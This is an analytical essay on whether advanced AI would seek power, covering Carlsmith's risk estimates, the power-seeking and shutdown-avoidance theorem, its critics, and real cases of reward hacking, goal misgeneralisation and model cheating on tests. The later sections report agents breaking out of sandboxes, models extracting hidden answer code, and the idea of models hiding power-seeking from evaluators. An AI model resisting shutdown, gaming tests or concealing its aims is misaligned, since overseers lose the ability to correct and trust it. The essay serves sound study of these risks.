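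The third and fifth premises, at 40% each, have the most room to rise. Carlsmith was unsure about the third because developers can select systems that score well but cannot directly control or understand their objectives. But a system is safe enough if it behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and he expected testing to expose many problems unless the system hid them. He gave the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of losing control of the world.

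Because the figures multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. If you put the third premise at 80%, the total rises from 5.1% to 10.3%. If you think people would nearly always contain the damage, and put the fifth at 10%, it falls to 1.3%. The first premise probably deserves a higher figure now than in 2021. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues also report that many now expect this within a decade. Treating the first premise as certain raises the total to 7.9%, and treating the second as certain too raises it to 9.9%.

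Changing one figure at a time is slightly artificial, though. If safe systems were very hard to build, we should expect more failures among the systems in use, so the fourth figure should rise with the third. Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and may therefore estimate the later probabilities too low.

Splitting the argument into many steps can lower the final estimate. Being 80% sure of each of six steps gives only 26% for the conclusion. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's method biases his estimate downwards in this way, and that it leads readers to ask whether a particular system will take power, when safety requires that no developer releases one that does. Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this proved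 little because he was already used to his own figures.

His figures are one thoughtful person's guesses, and he called them unstable. He got about 40% when he used high-end guesses for every premise. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. I would therefore put less weight on the total than on the table, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step in the table they reject.

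### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of the claim mathematically. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of reinforcement learning. It has states, actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function R gives every state a number, and the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

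They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have. In symbols:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward it can expect to collect from there under the reward function R. E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being in s. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

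An agent has more power in a state that gives it more options, whatever its goal. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a dead end, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two places to stay, it picks the better one. The better of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the agent's power is 2/3. With nine places, its power is 9/10.

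Suppose the agent must choose between shutdown and N other end states, and it stays forever in whichever it picks. If each of the N + 1 end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, shutdown is the best choice with probability 1/(N + 1). That is one in two with one alternative, one in ten with nine, and one in a thousand with 999. The agent does not need to fear death to avoid shutdown, because when there are many alternatives, one of them usually has a higher reward.

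Turner and colleagues used a count instead of assuming that every end state is equally likely to be best. They considered any reward function and rearranged its values among the states in every possible order. At the fork, if no two values are equal, shutdown has the highest value among the end states in exactly one of every N + 1 orders.

Their main theorem covers more complicated environments. It concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only the states it keeps visiting in the long run matter. One set of these long-run outcomes counts as "larger" than another if swapping the names of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be best, then for every reward function, at least as many of its reorderings make only the larger set optimal as make only the smaller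 set optimal. From this they derive that such agents tend not to end up in any one particular resting state. A shutdown state is a resting state because it has no exit, so the agents tend to avoid it.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on the final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

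The word "tend" means only that at least as many reorderings support the tendency as oppose it. The theorem does not guarantee the one-in-a-thousand odds of the simple fork, and Turner and colleagues leave open whether a richer environment always strengthens the tendency. The route to more power is also not always optimal. In one of their counterexamples, one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the route to less power is optimal two times out of three, because for most goals the other is a detour.

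They conjecture, but have not proved, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They also expect, again without proof, that their main conclusions hold for agents that see only part of their surroundings and do not act optimally, which describes nearly all real agents. They say outright that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and that they do not yet understand formally when a power-seeking agent would take power away from others.

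The theorem shows that avoiding shutdown requires no human instinct for survival, which answers a common complaint about the argument. Critics dispute how far it applies to real systems, which depends on how closely the goals that training produces resemble a random reordering. Developers do not choose rewards at random. If they managed to make shutdown on request the highest-scoring outcome, it would not matter how many alternatives the agent had. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage a harmful search for power.

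### Yudkowsky and Soares on goals nobody chose

The most forceful recent version of the case is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their central prediction, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. MIRI's leaders expect this to end in human extinction, and MIRI reports that they would put the chance above 90% without an aggressive response from governments.

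Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with current methods nobody chooses the system's goal, unlike in Russell's example, where someone chose the goal of curing cancer. Training selects for good behaviour, which many different goals could produce, as with the waterworks agent that learned to draw from the northern reservoir.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, but instead of that goal it gave them a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, which led to the same result in the world they lived in. People later invented sugar substitutes, such as sucralose, and contraceptives, which let them satisfy these desires without serving the original purpose. An observer a million years ago could hardly have predicted these inventions. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI's goals to look right while it has few options,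 but to diverge from ours in strange ways once it can reshape its surroundings.

The analogy with evolution shows that a training process can produce a capable mind with goals that differ from what the process selected for. But unlike evolution, developers can examine the results, notice the problem and change the training, at least while a model is too weak to stop them. They can also train directly on descriptions of what they want. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, who did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, but he still finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning sobering.

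The remaining step is to show that a goal nobody chose would be deadly. MIRI's *The problem* (2025), an essay that covers much the same ground as the book, argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, because most states of the world it could aim for are incompatible with human life. Not knowing its goal is therefore no reason to think good and bad outcomes equally likely. This is a counting argument like the one at the fork, and it has the same weakness. Most ways of arranging the letters on a page produce nonsense, but a trained language model hardly ever writes nonsense. The count matters only if training fails to steer towards the rare good goals, so the argument depends heavily on the evolution analogy.

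Carlsmith and MIRI agree on much of this reasoning but reach very different probabilities. For six equally likely premises to multiply to 90%, each would need to be about 98%. Whether powerful systems will arrive is not the main disagreement, since Carlsmith's total is only 9.9% even if his first two premises are treated as certain. Part of the gap exists because MIRI is writing about full superintelligence, and most of the rest comes from how hard each thinks it is to give a system acceptable goals and how likely people are to recover from a failure. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists Carlsmith's essay about the book among the book's critiques.

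### What the case depends on

All these versions assume that powerful systems will pursue goals over long periods. A system that answers a question and then has nothing further to achieve gains little from survival or wealth. MIRI expects companies to build goal-directed systems because they are useful, and Carlsmith mostly agrees. But he gave a 20% chance that the incentives to build them would be missing, perhaps because collections of specialised programs could do the same work without long-range planning.

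To attempt a takeover, the system must also care so little about human control, or so much about something else, that it finds removing that control acceptable. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous.

Thorstad also separates three claims that arguments for instrumental convergence often combine: power would help with many goals, many agents would therefore pursue it, and they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Omohundro's chess robot has no other values to restrain it. The theorem covers what is best for a single reward function and does not show that training leaves out the values that would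 restrain a search for power.

Developers would also have to miss the problem or fail to correct it in time. Carlsmith expects early failures in weaker systems to serve as warnings, and thinks the response to them might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. That is less likely if the systems' abilities grow very fast, if cautious developers fall behind competitors, or if a system hides its aims until it is strong.

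Finally, taking power has to be a better bet for the system than continuing to work with people. That depends on its chance of winning as well as its goal. A system that wants more computers might steal them, or be so useful that people buy them for it. If it expects to lose a fight, the second plan is better, and remains better as long as people can switch the system off.

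## The case that a capable AI would have no wish to rule

Many people who doubt that AI will take control of humans accept that it may become far more capable than humans, but doubt that it would want to rule anyone. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, which machines have not been through. The philosopher David Thorstad argues more narrowly that even if power is useful for almost any goal, nobody has shown that AI systems would pursue it as far as a takeover.

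### Where the drive to dominate comes from

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the evolutionary argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so it provides the means but not the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. They argue that AI systems, which did not go through natural selection, had no need to evolve such an instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

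LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Since males are presumably no cleverer than females, LeCun and Zador suggest that testosterone explains the difference. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

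Pinker makes the same point in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, and he thinks people wrongly assume that what is true of one primate species must be true of all minds. He had already complained in 2015 that stories of AI doom project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes his suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

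People who worry about an AI takeover often point out that gorillas are at our mercy because we are cleverer. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on AI and evolution, argues that this comparison cannot show what a mind with a different origin would want, because natural selection shaped both gorillas and humans. Two equally clever entities could have completely different aims, or have no aims and do nothing.

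This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will become ambitious just by becoming clever, but a much weaker one to Omohundro and Bostrom, who start from nearly the same premise. The claim that intelligence can serve any goal is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he used to argue that a brilliant machine might have a terrible goal. His machine could seek power without any drive to dominate, purely because power is useful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version of this argument, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot with no survival instinct could work out that it must keep running to finish its task. LeCun and Zador's article does not address this argument.

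The argument is also weaker for language models, because evolution influenced them indirectly. They learned from text written by people, and much of that text is about rivalry and ambition. They may have learned to describe these drives without acquiring them, but we cannot tell from their origin alone whether they have them.

Something like natural selection could also act on AI systems themselves. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "evolvable AI" in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects their warning in *What Does AI Want?*, and answers its title question with "nothing much". When companies choose which models to keep, the process resembles dog breeding and favours whatever developers and customers like. If agents could copy themselves across the internet without permission, the ones that spread fastest and were hardest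 to delete would become the most common. The evolutionary argument is therefore reassuring only as long as people decide which systems get copied.

### What LeCun and Pinker say now

LeCun's recent statements rely less on evolution. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents with rogue AI, including the one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test agents. But a system that does exactly what people ask can still cause harm, as Russell's imaginary cancer researcher does when it gives everyone tumours.

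At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule us. These claims are about what AI can do, and all of them could be true of a system that badly wanted power. The claim that current AI is not smart enough may also stop being true as AI improves. LeCun worries more about who owns the technology. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, quotes him as saying the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will mediate all the information people receive.

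Pinker has changed his mind on some points. In 2019 he called stories of accidental AI catastrophe self-refuting because he thought they required people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. He considered this absurd because modern societies have become obsessed with safety and have cut death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95% from their peaks.

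In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), standing by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous. But according to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The admission about recklessness weakens his earlier argument, which relied on developers being careful. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering under independent oversight.

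Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He sees any intelligent system as a set of mechanisms that solve some problems well and others badly. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last at practically everything. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also quotes Pinker's doubts from 2022 and 2023 about whether the models would keep improving, which they did.

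Alexander clearly has the stronger argument about ability, but it has little bearing on motives, since a model could improve at every task and still have no interest in power. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, notes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario, a superintelligent AI appears to be aligned, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills everyone with biological weapons. Pinker finds this incredible, and he may well be right. But his old complaint about alpha-male psychology does not apply, because the AI kills people for being in the way as it covers the land with factories and solar panels, not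 to defeat a rival.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad responds to the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence says that certain aims would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents will pursue them. Thorstad thinks this inference needs its own argument. An agent may have many goals and refuse to sacrifice the rest for one of them, just as Thorstad would not rob a bank. To predict what an agent will do, we have to know what else it values.

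An argument that AI would take over also has to establish what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue aims such as power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results.

An agent that pursues power may not want enough of it to rule humanity. Thorstad, for example, pursues money in the sense that he hopes his employer will pay him every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He doubts that people hold back only because they expect to fail, since most find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

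An AI might lack the conscience that Thorstad has as a human being, and he does not assume otherwise. He argues that people who predict a takeover have to show that a conscience, or whatever else might restrain the system, will be missing. He is right that they cannot show this by pointing out that power is useful.

However, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim than the case for takeover requires. It covers a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that some systems seek power and that people fail to stop them. Most people have never tried to conquer their neighbours, but there have been many conquerors in history. If companies run millions of powerful agents, the risk could still be serious even if nearly all of them have no wish to rule.

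### Understanding right and wrong

Thorstad then asks how badly misaligned a system would have to be to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He describes two ways a system could be that misaligned. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system gives far too little weight to the harm of people losing power. In "rapid swamping", the system may give that harm some weight, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm. The AI that cares slightly too much about green tea has neither problem.

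Thorstad accepts that training produces smaller faults. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems that cannot understand what their designers wanted.

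Pinker wrote in 2019 that intelligence includes the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context, so a machine clever enough to rewire our brains would not misunderstand a request as badly as the machines in the stories do. Thorstad cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

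Thorstad tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It replied that it would not, because its aim would be to end suffering and save lives, and giving people tumours would cause needless harm.

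This is decent evidence against the old fear of a machine that follows instructions like a malicious genie, but weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do. An agent can understand a rule and still break it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. Thorstad's question also named the harm and invited a refusal. A harder test would be to leave an agent alone with a long task and see whether it chose a harmful shortcut that nobody had mentioned.

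Training may even widen the gap between what a model understands and what it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers watching for power-seeking and penalising it. But power-seeking often leads to useful results, which developers reward, so training might teach a model to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. Knowing what its evaluators disapprove of helps a model hide it from them.

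Even so, moral understanding makes the developers' job easier. Unlike a chess program, a language model already has a concept of fairness, so developers can reward it for acting fairly and test whether it does. Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, has become fairly hopeful about this kind of work. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira introduces him as believing that technical alignment research is going better than expected, though Turner still puts the chance of doom at one in four.

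### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem by Turner and colleagues seemed to avoid these questions about values because it covers every possible reward function. Its main result is that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad first objects that this doesn't show a system would try to disempower people, since an agent can resist being switched off without any wish to rule. He thinks shutdown avoidance matters later in the argument, when someone asks why people couldn't just unplug a system that was trying to disempower them.

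The theorem's definition of power adds to the confusion. An agent has power in this sense if it is well placed to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues suggest that their results extend to agents taking resources from others, but they acknowledge that this is a conjecture.

This objection holds, although avoiding shutdown can still do harm. If people cannot switch off a system that runs something important, they have lost control of an important decision. But a system whose only goal is to stay on has no obvious reason to take other decisions from them, unless they keep trying to turn it off.

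The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Instrumental divergence*, he asked what an agent would choose if its desires were random. As Thorstad reports, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering humanity might not do that, because it could leave an agent with fewer others to trade, argue or play chess with.

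Gallow also distinguishes keeping an option open from making it as secure as possible. A traveller may pay extra for a ticket that allows a change of date, but that does not mean she will buy the airline to prevent cancellations. Many arguments that AI would take over depend on agents making their options as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that we cannot show that agents would seek power in any troubling sense without assuming more about what they are like and what they want.

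### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad's most inventive objection uses the theorem's own reasoning to make an AI harmless. In the earlier example, an agent must choose between shutdown and nine other end states. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the best for it, it will choose shutdown only one time in ten. Thorstad proposes replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network.

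Suppose Dreamland has 91 of the 100 possible end states, so that the best one is in Dreamland 91 times out of 100. By the same reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive, most agents should go to Dreamland and stay there. If that is right, engineers can easily fix the problem by teaching their AI systems about Dreamland. If agents wouldn't go, it is presumably because a clever agent would notice that all 91 states are nearly the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

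Dreamland succeeds as an objection to the theorem, though it would be useless as a real safety measure. Most goals that companies would pay for, such as curing cancer, are about the outside world, and an agent cannot achieve them in Dreamland, however many options it has there. Most commercially useful agents would therefore stay out. But predicting this requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was impressive because it seemed to require no such knowledge.

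Thorstad also objects to the reorderings that the theorem counts. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value of at most 2 will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling these values among the states would make the agent prefer to keep running, but it acts on the values it has. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them.

Thorstad illustrates this with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime comes out as the best choice. It doesn't follow that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, because the values he was raised with were not assigned at random. Adding more crimes to the list would not have made him more likely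 to commit one either.

Training does not shuffle values either, so this objection also succeeds against the theorem. But it doesn't follow that training favours good values. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that stays running and has plenty of computing power will finish more of them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment with text-based games in which the models fine-tuned to maximise their score took the most power-seeking actions. The objection also limits Gallow's result. If real agents do not have random desires, we can't conclude much about them from what agents with random desires would do, whether alarming or reassuring.

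### How much power would be enough

Thorstad's argument about degree is strongest for systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. To take control of humanity, such a system would have to want power very badly and fight hard for it. A far more capable system might do the same damage with much less ambition. The engineer in Hawking's comparison floods the anthill to generate electricity, with no wish to rule ants. Similarly, a system that sought only moderate power by its own standards might still take so much that the loss would be disastrous for people.

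Tarsney (2025) supports part of this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which uses decision theory to examine whether power is useful for almost any goal. He found some truth in the idea but limited value for prediction, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A seat in parliament is more useful than a laboratory to someone who wants to change the law, but less useful to someone who wants to cure a disease. However, he found that the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense because someone who controlled nearly everything could have both the seat and the laboratory.

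In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with LeCun that the most intelligent people do not run the world. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that training a model to write excellent code gives it neither. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking humanity. No AI would need a wish to rule for this to happen, but if people could not later take back what they had lost to such firms, the outcome would still be a takeover.

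An AI whose values were good and firm enough could be very powerful and still leave people in charge, just as Thorstad said he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. But an AI that cared about people only a little might behave well while the possible gains were small, then stop when they became enormous. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping. Until then, people could not tell from an AI's good behaviour which kind it was.

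## The case that the danger is faulty programming, not intent

Some people who worry about AI expect accidents rather than deliberate harm. They think software can do great damage without any intent, so whether people have built and tested a machine properly matters more than whether it would want to rule. The teacher of AI who wrote to Hawking in 2015 held roughly this view, and LeCun made a similar argument when he blamed badly designed sandboxes for the break-in at Hugging Face. Good evidence supports this view, because all three defects in the waterworks example have occurred in real systems.

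### A reversed sign in training

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. They showed people four continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the best. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its prediction became the rating r.

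A model that pursues the rating alone ends up writing text that scores well and makes no sense. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the way the original model wrote. The full reward was:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. If π is much larger than ρ, the logarithm is large and the reward falls. The number β sets how strong the penalty is.

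While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would have changed the formula to −r + β × log(π / ρ), and the model would have produced gibberish, because it would have earned points both for text that people disliked and for text that no longer resembled English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and the formula became −r − β × log(π / ρ). The model therefore earned points for text that people disliked, while the penalty for unnatural text worked as intended.

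Some invented figures, with β at 0.1, make the difference clear:

| Continuation | r | log(π / ρ) | Intended reward | Whole formula reversed | Reward after the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Obscene and fluent | −3 | 2 | −3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 50 | −6 | 6 | −4 |

Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever text gets the highest reward. Under the intended formula, that was cheerful text. Changing the sign of the whole formula would have rewarded gibberish most, but the actual bug gave the highest reward to obscene text.

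OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the ratings used to train a model. The people rating the text had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit passages, so the model soon wrote nothing else, a result the researchers called "maximally bad output". They were asleep while the training ran and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested letting anyone rating the text stop the training, as workers in Toyota's factories can halt production by pulling a cord.

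The reversed sign at the waterworks was outside the agent, but OpenAI's was in the training code, so it changed the model's weights. Correcting the code does not repair a model already trained with it. Someone has to retrain the model, which was cheap with GPT-2 but would be far more expensive with a leading model today.

### Outdated instructions in Grok

A bug can also alter how a finished model behaves without changing its weights. On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update the night before had brought back some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The instructions were for Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending politically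 correct people, match the tone of the post it was answering, and reply like a human.

xAI ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible. It concluded that they had led Grok to put engaging the user above its own core values, and to echo any extremist views already present in a conversation. The company deleted the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is true in that nobody had changed the weights. But the lines xAI blamed do not mention Hitler. The model could produce Nazi rhetoric because it had learned to in training, and a few careless sentences were enough to trigger it.

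Calling the episode a "bug" also slightly understates the problem. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Engadget adds that Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting from users, which an instruction to match other people's tone does not easily explain. So the episode probably involved some bad judgement as well as outdated code. Still, nothing suggests that Grok was pursuing a plan, and the engineers could remove the fault within a day by switching the chatbot off and deleting a few lines.

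### The boat that never finished its race

The best-known example of a badly chosen objective dates from December 2016, when OpenAI was training agents to play video games. In one game, CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. They earn points for hitting targets along the route, but none for getting closer to the finish. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

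OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game that found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players. The code worked, and the agent was good at earning the points it was rewarded for, but the researchers had wanted it to finish the race.

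OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy, since a person watching the boat would have marked it down. The GPT-2 project used human feedback three years later and had a milder version of the same problem. In another part of that project, the researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction to penalise copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and a rater in a hurry can check it quickly, so the model learned to copy whole sentences. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The researchers thought the human summaries were better, but their raters preferred the copied ones.

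### Too many keys

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the code and the reward are right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent in Thorstad's example of keys and chests. It moved through a maze and earned a reward for each chest it opened, using up one key each time. In training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that went after every key did very well.

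The researchers then put twice as many keys as chests in the maze. The agent still detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned a reward.

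Testing would have exposed this only if somebody had thought of the right maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a similar game to work out which levels can reveal the wrong goal. An agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests in most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but it makes long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. Once developers know what to vary, the fix can be small. In the coin experiment, which Langosco and colleagues also ran, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly.

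Medical software has had the same problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, mentions models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on scans from elsewhere. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but it fits goal misgeneralisation better, because the shortcut worked until the models were given unfamiliar scans.

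### The same defects in newer models

Models have become far more capable since then, but developers still reward things they did not mean to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the cause of a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality if users selected it, and the reward for sounding nerdy turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of the word.

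The habit also spread to responses without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused text from its models in later training. The company saw the first clear signs in November 2025. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was in training and had the habit too. Nobody was hurt, but this defect lasted for months, while xAI found the one in Grok within hours. A single goblin in an answer looks like a joke, so it doesn't attract attention as quickly as a chatbot's praise for Hitler.

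Cheating on tests is a more serious problem. In 2025 the independent evaluator METR found that AI cheated in 80% of its runs on one task, according to a table Rogero reproduces. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions made no difference, and asking it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended raised the figure to 95%.

METR (2026) later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also estimated the length of the tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but METR considered neither figure reliable.

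Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. But Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that on the same test Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, and Grok 4.7 about half the time. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, found a similar spread with its own test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* lists cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, and 78% for Grok.

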